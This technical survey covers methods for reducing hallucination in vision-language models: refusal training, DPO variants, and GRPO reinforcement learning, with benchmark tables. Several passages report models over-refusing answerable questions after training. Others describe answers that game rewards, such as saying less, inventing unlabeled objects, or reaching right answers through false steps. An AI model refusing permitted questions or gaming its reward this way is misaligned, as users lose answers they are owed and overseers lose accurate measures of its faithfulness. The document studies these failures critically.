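Supervised training on refusals makes models refuse much more often. Zhu and colleagues trained models on honest answers written by GPT-4o and o1, mixed with an equal number of examples from another dataset to discourage needless refusals. After training, InternVL2.5-8B refused 96% of the test questions, up from 13%, and the 2B version refused 99%, up from 14%.

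The models had learned to refuse, but they became less able (or less inclined) to explain what was missing from the image. GPT-4o rated their reasons for refusing on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 means the model gave none. The average fell from 5.1 to 3.3 for the larger model and from 6.5 to 3.6 for the smaller one.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, examined more closely whether refusing shows that a model has detected missing evidence. They tested three newer models on 900 MoHoBench questions about images that none of the training had used. The last column gives the higher of the rates with and without an instruction to refuse if the evidence is insufficient.

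| Model | Refuses, original | Refuses after supervised training | Trained model both refuses and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | up to 30.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | up to 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | up to 17.7% |

A reply that says the image doesn't show the answer and then gives one anyway can still mislead the user, so the refusal rate alone overstates the gain.

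Refusals in the original models also depended heavily on the prompt. A vague instruction to refuse requests that "should not be answered" raised refusals by 18 to 41 points on the same images and questions. When the instruction to refuse if evidence is insufficient came after the question instead of before it, refusals fell by about 8 points in both InternVL models and rose by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL. This effect of position suggests that refusals depended on more than whether the model had noticed missing evidence.

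### Refusing questions that the image can answer

Suresh and colleagues also asked every trained model to explain what was in each of the 176 test images, and none refused, so the true refusal rate is probably below 2%. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, changed by at most about two points, which could be due to chance.

This is reassuring about general requests but is weak evidence about specific questions. A model could learn to answer any request for a description and still refuse most questions that resemble the refusal examples. A stricter test would include answerable and unanswerable questions of the same form about the same image, such as what color a bus is and where it is going. The closest result for trained models comes from CP-Bench, where they wrongly disputed about a quarter of the true premises.

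In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested models on about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They made the unanswerable ones by hiding or blurring evidence, adding contradictions, or rewriting questions so that they needed missing information. Without training any models, they compared a standard prompt, a prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers, and a setup in which a second copy of the model checked the answer and could replace it with "I don't know". The table covers the 553 questions based on MMMU. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

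| Model and setup | Answerable questions right | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 60.7% | 1.2% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | 59.7% | 41.7% | about 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second copy | 38.2% | 82.9% | about 50% |
| GPT-5, standard | 68.3% | 4.9% | about 1% |
| GPT-5, warning | 61.8% | 37.2% | about 11% |
| GPT-5, second copy | 53.6% | 61.7% | about 22% |

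Both models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. The warning helped Claude a lot and did little harm, while using a second copy as a checker made it abstain on half of the answerable questions. Some of those abstentions were probably sensible, since Claude got about 39% of the answerable questions wrong under the standard prompt. But its share of correct answers also fell by more than 20 points, so the checker must have rejected many right answers too.

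Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need training in when to abstain, rather than better prompts or more agents. This is plausible because the models rarely abstained by default, but the experiment compared only prompts and agents. The refusal training on MoHoBench made models abstain far more often than any prompt did in this experiment, but nobody has run those trained models on a test like this one, which also includes answerable questions of the same kind.

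## Training on pairs of better and worse answers

Supervised training gives a model one target answer per question and never shows it a wrong answer labeled as wrong. If the target for the garage photograph is "The SUV is black," then at the last word the loss raises the probability of "black" and lowers that of every other word, including both "white," which would be false, and "dark," which would be true. Xu (2026) argues in *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* that models therefore often fail to separate plausible answers from ones the image supports. Negative instructions don't solve this, because each still has a single target.

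A preference pair consists of two answers to the same image and question, with a label for the better one. If the answers are "The SUV is black" and "The SUV is white", they differ only in the color, so training can target that error. If they are two long descriptions with several mistakes each, the label shows only which is better overall. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) divide the difference between two answers into what people really prefer, superficial features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. A model can learn the superficial features instead of the real preference, and the random variation increases the number of pairs it needs.

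### The DPO objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs directly. For an image $m$, a question $q$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m,q)}\right)$$

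Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before DPO. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

Suppose the reference model gives "The SUV is black" a probability of 20% and "The SUV is white" 30%. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If the trained model later gives "black" 40% and "white" 10%, the log ratios are $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and $\log \tfrac{1}{3} \approx -1.10$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is about 0.179 and the loss is 0.608.

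The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. If the probabilities had instead fallen to 10% for "black" and 2.5% for "white", the loss would be exactly the same, although the model would give the correct answer half as often as before. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, report that the preferred answer's probability often does fall during DPO. They add an "anchor" term that looks at the preferred answer alone:

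$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \delta\right)$$

With $\delta = 0$, this term is 0.66 when "black" rises to 40% and 0.73 when it falls to 10%, so it favors the first outcome.

DPO is a shortcut for an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model learns to score answers. DPO instead expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

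$$r(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} + \beta \log Z(m,q)$$

The term $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute in practice. But DPO models the probability that people prefer $y_w$ as $\sigma(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m,q,y_l))$. Both answers share the same image and question, so $Z$ cancels.

### How researchers make the pairs

Sun, Shen and colleagues used the older method to train LLaVA-RLHF (2023). They trained a reward model on 10,000 human judgments of which answer was better, then used reinforcement learning on 72,000 examples to train LLaVA-RLHF to give answers that scored higher. Because a reward model can also misread an image, they gave theirs text descriptions of the image to check answers against.

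Yu, Yao and colleagues instead had annotators correct the false parts of answers that Muffin-13B, an early multimodal model, gave to 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers average 64 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. Each original answer and its correction form a pair with few other differences. In the training loss, the changed words count five times as much as the rest.

RLAIF-V (2024) used an open model instead of people to judge answers. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that RLAIF-V samples several answers from one model with the same prompt and settings, so that style doesn't separate good answers from bad ones. It then splits each answer into claims, turns the claims into questions and uses LLaVA-NeXT to check them.

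A fourth approach starts from a correct answer and inserts mistakes to create the rejected one. POVID (2024) used GPT-4V to do this.

Liu, Song and colleagues tested released models of all four kinds. Object HalBench applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of COCO images. The table shows the share of Object HalBench descriptions that contain a false object and the share of unfaithful answers to MMHal-Bench's 96 questions.

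| Method | Source of the preference | Data | Base model | Object HalBench, before and after | MMHal-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | People compare whole answers | 10,000 comparisons | LLaVA, 7B | 56.5%, 55.4% | 56.2%, 66.7% |
| RLHF-V | People correct segments | 1,400 pairs | Muffin-13B | 53.0%, 8.5% | 66.7%, 56.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Open model checks claims | 74,800 pairs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.5%, 9.9% | 56.2%, 39.6% |
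| POVID | GPT-4V inserts errors | 17,000 pairs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.5%, 35.9% | 56.2%, 56.2% |

The rows differ in base model, amount of data and training method, so comparing them can't establish which kind of pair is best. The "before" figures for LLaVA-RLHF are also those of LLaVA-1.5, but LLaVA-RLHF started from a different version of LLaVA. In Yu, Yao and colleagues' tests, 38.1% of descriptions from the 13B version of LLaVA-RLHF named an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 63.0% for the original LLaVA.

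Part of RLHF-V's improvement came before the preference training, when Yu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of short questions that people had answered. In a test where people marked the errors in 146 answers, the share with any error fell from 74.7% to 65.1% after this step and to 55.5% after the preference training, so the first step accounts for half of the total drop. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 didn't reduce object errors, though, which went from 33.6% to 34.3% and then fell to 21.9% after training on the pairs. With plain DPO, which puts no extra weight on corrected words, 57.5% of answers had an error. That is only three more answers than with the weighting, so the weighting may not matter much.

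Yu, Yao and colleagues also compared corrections with rankings on the same base model, Muffin. Training on 200 corrections reduced errors about as much as training on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings. But the corrected answers came from Muffin itself, whereas the ranked ones came from LLaVA, which could explain part of the advantage.

LLaVA-RLHF's human rankings also did worse than other pairs in a later test on another model. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after DPO with two sets of 10,000 pairs. Training on the LLaVA-RLHF pairs raised the share of descriptions with a false object from 54.7% to 58.3%, while training on pairs from VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V had rated answers from many models, lowered it to 49.0%.

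### Preferences that ignore the image

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models learn anything from the images during DPO. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small multimodal model, on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, once normally and once with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, though the one trained without images may have been slightly ahead. This suggests that DPO had mostly taught the model which text looks better, regardless of the image. After normal DPO, Bunny also often accepted false descriptions in a question.

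The experiment is less conclusive than it seems, because normal DPO barely improved Bunny, and two kinds of training that both have little effect will give similar results. With normal DPO, Bunny's MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and its unfaithful answers fell from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two questions. Style may also predict the better answer more often in VLFeedback than in pairs from a single model, because twelve different models wrote its answers.

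Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes. The model should find the preferred answer more probable with the original image $m_w$ than with an altered one, $m_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l,q)}\right)$$

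The answer is the same in both terms, so the model can't lower this loss by preferring certain wording. The altered image is a random crop containing less than a fifth of the original. A crop of the garage might show only the ceiling, in which case "The SUV is black" should become less probable. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO, image and anchor terms.

The comparison with plain DPO uses the same base models, pairs and training settings:

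| Model | MMHal-Bench, unfaithful answers | Object HalBench, descriptions with a false object | AMBER, CHAIR | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 58% | 43.0% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 7.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 4.9% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57% | 54.7% | 7.4% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 6.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 4.4% | 52.4% |

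For LLaVA-1.5, mDPO reduced false objects without lowering coverage below the original model's level, so the model didn't improve simply by saying less. Bunny lost eight points of coverage, which probably explains part of its improvement. Experts who compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench rated mDPO's as good or better in 89% of cases.

### A correction to the remedy

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) found a mistake in the derivation of mDPO's image term. In ordinary DPO, $Z(m,q)$ cancels because both answers belong to the same image. Here the images differ, so a constant remains:

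$$c = \beta \log Z(m_w,q) - \beta \log Z(m_l,q)$$

If $u$ is the number inside $\sigma$ in the image loss, the correct loss is $-\log \sigma(u + c)$, and mDPO in effect sets $c$ to zero.

The consequences are fairly mild. The constant doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so omitting it doesn't change the direction in which any one pair pushes the model. It changes only the weight of the push, which should be $\sigma(-(u+c))$ but is $\sigma(-u)$ in mDPO. With $u = 0$ and $c = 1$, for example, the weight should be 0.27, but mDPO uses 0.50. As a result, some pairs get too much influence and others too little.

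Their alternative, SymMPO, avoids the problem by comparing two answers under each image. For every image $m$, they find the most similar other image $m'$ in the dataset and obtain a correct answer for each, $y$ and $y'$. The central part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(m,q,y) - r(m,q,y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(m',q,y') - r(m',q,y)\big)$$

Suppose $m'$ shows a similar garage with a white SUV. The model must then prefer "black" for the first photo and "white" for the second. Each bracket contains only one image, so $Z$ cancels. A preference based on text alone can't lower the loss. If the model favors $y$ by a margin $d$ regardless of the image, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$, which is lowest when $d = 0$.

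Liu, Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same 21,400 image-question pairs. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared LLaVA's sampled answers with a detailed caption from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. It then wrote the better answer from the claims that matched the caption and the worse answer from those that didn't.

| Training | Object HalBench, false-object descriptions | MMHal-Bench, unfaithful answers | AMBER, yes/no accuracy | HallusionBench accuracy |
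|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% | 41.7% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% | 40.2% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% | 42.8% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% | 44.3% |

Plain DPO produced the fewest false objects in descriptions but did not improve answers to yes/no questions, where both image-based methods helped a lot. The 13B model showed the same pattern. Liu, Song and colleagues suspect that their reference captions miss fine details, which would add noise to the pairs and affect descriptions most. They may be right, but plain DPO used the same captions, so this noise alone may not explain why the image-based methods did worse on descriptions.

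SymMPO's gains over mDPO are small and may not come from the theoretical correction, because SymMPO also uses different images and extra answers. When Liu, Song and colleagues removed $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$, AMBER accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.7%, and the share of descriptions with a false object improved slightly, from 19.5% to 18.1%.

The choice of pairs seems to matter more than the choice of loss. After plain DPO training on VLFeedback, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned false objects in 49.0% of its descriptions, compared with 12.9% after the same training on these pairs. The two tests come from different papers, and this set has about twice as many pairs as VLFeedback, but the gap is much larger than any between the three methods here.

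### Answers the model might actually give

Some pairs probably work better partly because their answers resemble the model's own. Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition that includes any answer to which the reference model assigns a non-trivial probability.

Suppose the reference model gives a preferred answer a probability of 1 in $10^{20}$. Even if DPO multiplied this by $10^{13}$, the model would give the answer only once in ten million attempts. Yet the pair would have little further effect on training, because with $\beta = 0.1$ and no change in the rejected answer's probability, its weight would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. Rejected answers can be just as uninformative, since making an answer rarer has little direct effect if the model would never have given it.

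*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang et al., 2025) addresses this problem with a method called OPA-DPO. The model first answers questions about images, and GPT-4V corrects the false parts but keeps the rest. The researchers then fine-tune the model on both the original and the corrected answers, which makes the model more likely to produce the corrections, and run DPO on the fine-tuned model. Microsoft Research describes the method as a way to use expert corrections while staying close to the model's own outputs.

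Yang and colleagues report that training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 4,800 examples gave hallucination rates 13.26% lower on AMBER and 5.39% lower on Object HalBench than the previous best method, which used 16,000 examples. That comparison changes both the data and the method. The fine-tuning step also trains the model to imitate a stronger one. This approach backfired when Chen, Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on Qwen3-VL's captions. It may help here because GPT-4V edits the model's own answers and so adds fewer details that the model can't detect in the image.

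Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, provide cleaner evidence. Their method, ViPSy, creates pairs in four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5-7B describes an image several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each description.
2. A judge model compares each new picture with the original and lists the objects they share. Objects that recur across comparisons form a "cue".
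3. LLaVA writes eight descriptions of the original image with the cue as a hint.
4. The judge picks the description that best fits the image and the one that fits it worst.

In one experiment, Nam and Jeong changed only the model that wrote the descriptions in step 3. The table averages five error measures from Object HalBench and AMBER after DPO on the resulting pairs:

| Model that wrote both answers | Average error |
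|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 3.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.00 |

All three outside models are much stronger than LLaVA-1.5, yet their answers made worse training data. This supports the on-policy argument, although the stronger models may also have mentioned details that LLaVA can't see. Nam and Jeong don't report AMBER's coverage, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from descriptions that mention less. The abstract of *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* also reports that on-policy data work significantly better. It says existing labeling methods can leave false claims in the preferred answers, and proposes a trained classifier to keep them out.

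The cue also reduced the average error, which was 7.14 without it. The choice of judge mattered little, as two other judges agreed with the default on more than 95% of selections.

Newer models gained much less from ViPSy. The average error fell by 85% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but by only 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 9.48 to 8.16) and 22% for InternVL3.5-8B (from 8.66 to 6.78). Most results in this field are for LLaVA-1.5, so preference training probably helps current models less than those results suggest.

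Zhang, Li and colleagues build pairs from the model's own (on-policy) answers by changing the image it is given. In one type of pair, the model writes the preferred answer with an extra close-up of the region it attends to most, and the rejected answer with that region partly erased. In another, it writes the rejected answer from a noisy copy of the image. The pairs stay close to the model's usual output because it writes every answer, and the answers in each pair differ because the visual input differs.

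### Stopping at the first false sentence

When a training pair consists of two full descriptions, it can be unclear where the errors began. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that false objects become more common toward the end of a description. When they removed the false objects from the second sentence and let the model continue, the later sentences contained fewer false objects and more real ones, which suggests that one mistake makes others more likely.

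The SENTINEL method builds pairs one sentence at a time. The model samples several versions of the next sentence, and two object detectors check the image for the objects each version mentions. The method labels a sentence false if it mentions an object that neither detector finds, and true if both detectors find every object it mentions. It ignores objects that only one detector finds. It then pairs a true sentence with a false one that follows the same text. Finally, it adds a true sentence to the description and repeats the process, so the text before each new pair contains no detected errors.

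Peng, Yang and colleagues report that SENTINEL led to about 92% fewer hallucinations on Object HalBench and 65% fewer on AMBER. In Nam and Jeong's tests, it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image from 51.3% to 5.3%. The model's accuracy on MMStar, a test of general ability, hardly changed. But the benefit may not extend far beyond descriptions, since LLaVA-1.5 still accepted nearly all false premises after this training.

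Peng, Yang and colleagues chose preferred sentences that refer to objects already in the description, because this preserved general performance better. This choice might also teach the model to introduce fewer new objects, which would lower the error rate without improving perception.

### Using yes/no answers to check descriptions

The detectors in SENTINEL may be unnecessary if the model can check its own sentences. In one example from Chen, Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a wall clock that wasn't in the image, but correctly answered "no" when asked whether there was one. They call this the gap between generating and verifying, and suggest that a direct question makes the model rely less on what usually comes next in a description.

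In a test on COCO images, researchers deleted false objects from the descriptions if LLaVA-1.5-7B denied that they were present when asked directly. The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of false objects among all objects mentioned fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

These figures show that the model has some unused knowledge, but not how well a self-check would work in practice. Chen, Yang and colleagues asked only about objects they already knew were absent. A model that always answered "no" would have removed every error in this test, but in normal use it would also remove every real object.

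Their training method, OSCAR (2026), uses such checks to rank the model's own sentences. It explores different ways to continue a description with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each branch adds a sentence, and the search spends more time on branches that have led to good results. A branch gets two scores:

- **For the sentence:** the model answers whether the sentence mentions objects that aren't in the image. The score is the probability it gives to "no".
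- **For the whole description:** the model finishes the description. If this names any COCO object that isn't in the image's labels, the score is zero. Otherwise, it is a rating of the description's logic, fluency and lack of repetition.

The second score can identify a sentence that is true but tends to lead to false ones. OSCAR then pairs the best complete description with the worst, and good sentences with poor alternatives at the same point in the description. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on 120,000 such pairs, then used the improved model to create new pairs, for three rounds in all.

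| Model | Object HalBench, false-object descriptions | AMBER, CHAIR | AMBER, coverage | POPE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.0% | 7.6% | 49.6% | 85.9 |
| After round 1 | 32.0% | 5.6% | 46.0% | 86.0 |
| After round 2 | 28.6% | 5.1% | 45.4% | 86.1 |
| After round 3 | 27.6% | 4.5% | 45.7% | 86.2 |

Despite its name, OSCAR (Online Self-Calibration) depends heavily on human labels. One round with the tree search and only the model's own sentence check reduced the share of descriptions with a false object from 49.0% to 45.6%. With the search and only the whole-description score, which uses COCO labels, the share fell to 44.0%, and with both scores it fell to 32.0%. The COCO part of the whole-description score measures almost the same thing as Object HalBench, so the training partly optimizes what the benchmark measures. Coverage fell by about four points, which suggests that the model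 also became more cautious.

Imitating a model's own best answers may work about as well as training it on pairs of better and worse ones, if the best answers are good enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the original LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 of OSCAR's preferred answers, using ordinary supervised training and no rejected answers. Its CHAIR on AMBER was 4.5%, the same as after three rounds of DPO, and 15.4% of its descriptions contained a false object, compared with 17.2% after DPO. They don't report coverage for this version.

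### Easy and difficult pairs

Pairs also differ in how hard it is to tell the better answer from the worse one. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers contain inserted errors or come from prompts that weaken the role of the image. During DPO, the reward gap between the two answers grew quickly for pairs with obvious differences and stayed smaller for pairs with subtle ones. They argue that the model overfits to the easy pairs and loses general ability as a result.

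DA-DPO estimates a pair's difficulty from CLIP's score for how well each answer matches the image and the probability LLaVA-1.5 assigns to each answer. A pair is easy if the preferred answer scores much higher than the other. DA-DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a factor between 1 and 2, with higher values for easier pairs. The loss on an easy pair then approaches zero after a smaller change in the model, so the model moves less far from the reference.

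| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER, descriptions with a false object | AMBER, coverage | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4% | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 45.3% |
| DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 59.8% |

Both trained versions use the same base model and pairs, but the DPO row comes from another team's released model, so other training details may differ. When Qiu, Ning and colleagues trained the 13B model both ways themselves, GQA accuracy fell much less, from 63.0% to 60.9% with DPO and 61.5% with DA-DPO. False objects were still clearly less common in descriptions after DA-DPO, appearing in 32.2% of them compared with 45.7% after DPO.

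They also trained the 7B model separately on each quarter of the pairs, from hardest to easiest by CLIP's estimate. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with a false object was 41.3%, 43.0%, 51.0% and 52.7%, so training on the easiest pairs barely improved on the original 54.7%. LLaVA's estimate of difficulty showed no such trend. Some of the hardest pairs may be mislabeled, with a correct answer marked as "rejected".

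Xu took a related approach with a much larger model, based on the 70B version of Llama 3. The training data had roughly 50,000 to 120,000 pairs, in which the rejected answers differ only slightly from the preferred ones. Some pairs contrast an answer that disputes a false premise with one that accepts it. On 839 test scenarios, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer 276 times and the original's 207 times, with most of the rest tied. But Xu also favored longer preferred answers in training, and GPT-4o judged overall quality, so this modest gain doesn't directly measure a reduction in false claims.

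## Reinforcement learning and models that reason before answering

In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions during training and receives a score, or reward, for each answer, whereas in DPO it learns from pairs of answers that someone has already labeled. Developers use reinforcement learning mainly to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before a final answer. The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. Several studies suggest that the resulting models make more mistakes about what an image shows.

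### How GRPO works

Most multimodal reasoning models learn through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same question. With four answers, one step goes like this:

1. The model answers the question four times, and the answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.
2. The mean reward is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5.
3. The standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing by it gives +1, −1, −1 and +1, the "advantages" of the four answers.
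4. Training raises the probability of every token in the first and last answers and lowers the probability of every token in the other two.

If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For a token in an answer with advantage $A$, let $\rho$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training maximizes

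$$\begin{cases} A\,\min(\rho,\ 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A > 0 \\ A\,\max(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, minus a penalty for moving far from a reference model. The constant $\varepsilon$ limits each update. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, making a token in a good answer more than 20% likelier brings no further gain.

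The formula gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose a model describes the garage in six sentences, five of them true and one about a motorcycle that isn't there. If any false object reduces the reward to 0, the whole description might get an advantage of −1. Training then makes the true sentence "The SUV is black" less probable, along with the false one about the motorcycle.

Comparing several answers partly corrects this. If all four descriptions mention the black SUV, two of them make that sentence more likely and two make it less likely, so the effects largely cancel. But if only the six-sentence description mentions the bicycle, training only makes that true detail less likely. Long descriptions are more likely to contain a mistake, so the model may learn to say less. SENTINEL's sentence-level pairs mostly avoid this problem because they compare single sentences that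 follow the same text.

### More mistakes after reinforcement learning

In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways and tested it on POPE, VideoHallucer (a test of false claims about video) and MathVista (mathematics questions with images).

| Training | POPE | VideoHallucer | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | 46.5 | 63.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.2 | 43.5 | 54.7 |
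| GRPO | 83.6 | 42.3 | 69.3 |
| GRPO with their changes | 88.7 | 50.8 | 69.4 |

Plain GRPO improved performance on mathematics but lowered scores on both hallucination benchmarks. The drop on POPE is small enough that label errors could account for it. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered both scores, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

Pan and colleagues propose three causes and a remedy for each. The last two columns show the scores when they left out each remedy in turn and kept the others.

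| Proposed cause | Remedy | POPE without it | VideoHallucer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong or unfocused early description misleads later steps | The model plans and writes a caption before reasoning, and earns a reward for the caption | 85.2 | 47.6 |
| The model explores too few different answers and becomes overconfident | Training uses only the half of the questions whose rewards vary most over 64 answers | 87.5 | 49.4 |
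| Learning from one example disturbs answers to unrelated ones | An extra loss regulates how strongly examples affect each other | 86.8 | 48.3 |

For the caption reward, a text-only language model receives the question and the caption but not the image. The caption earns the reward if that model answers correctly. Removing only this reward, while keeping the caption, lowered the POPE score to 86.6.

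All three remedies seem to help, but that doesn't prove the proposed causes are right. Choosing questions with varied rewards, for instance, would help with any kind of task. If a model is right 95% of the time, about 81% of four-answer groups will be entirely correct, which gives GRPO no training signal from those groups. The tests also cover only one base model.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight released reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. All eight did worse than their base models across five tests of perception and hallucination. Models trained only with reinforcement learning generally did better than those that first had supervised training on reasoning examples. Different teams trained the models on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either method. Some of the tests also measure general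 visual accuracy, and choosing the wrong answer from four options isn't quite the same as inventing an object.

### Right answers from false steps

A reward for the final answer can also reinforce false statements. *Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B refers to a right triangle that isn't in the diagram but still reaches the correct answer. With such a reward, GRPO would make the whole response more probable, including the reference to the triangle.

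Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen models with rewards for answers and format, then compared their perception with that of the original models on 50 problems. The older model's perception changed on six problems, five in one direction and one in the other (p = 0.22). The newer model's also changed on six, split four to two (p = 0.69). They conclude that this training fails to improve perception effectively. But with only six differing problems, even a five-to-one split isn't statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

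Many of the errors that remain after this training seem to be visual. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a GRPO-trained model and attributed 67% to mistakes in perception, such as matching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. In Xiao and colleagues' smaller samples, the share was 68% to 78%. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often false steps lead to right answers.

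A stronger test is to take the images away during training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems with real, random or blank images. They then tested it with real images on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Images during GRPO training | Average score, 3B model | Average score, 7B model |
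|---|---|---|
| No GRPO training | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Real | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Random, from other problems | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| Blank | 42.3 | 53.2 |

The larger model gained about as much from training with wrong images as with correct ones, while the smaller model gained about twice as much from correct images as from wrong ones. Before training, the 7B model solved 9.7% of the geometry problems with a blank image, and in those cases GRPO would reward whatever it had made up about the diagram. The experiment shows that a model can improve on these rewards without learning to see better, but it did not measure how often the models made false claims.

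False claims in the reasoning also tend to come with false claims in the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found a correlation above 0.96 between the CHAIR scores of the reasoning and the answer. It also found about five times as many hallucinations in passages of loose association as in ordinary reasoning. The paper concludes that errors spread from the reasoning to the answer. This is plausible, but difficult images could also cause errors in both.

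### What a reward can check

Training can reward faithfulness directly only if there is a way to check it, and each of the main ways has a loophole. The examples again use the garage photograph.

| Basis of the reward | How an answer could score well without being faithful or informative |
|---|---|
| Object labels | Mention only the SUV, or invent a fire extinguisher, which COCO doesn't label |
| Questions with known answers | Guess that the SUV is black because many cars are |
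| A rubric, or list of facts to include | Include every listed fact and add a motorcycle |
| A model's judgment | Make claims that the judge can't check or tends to overrate |

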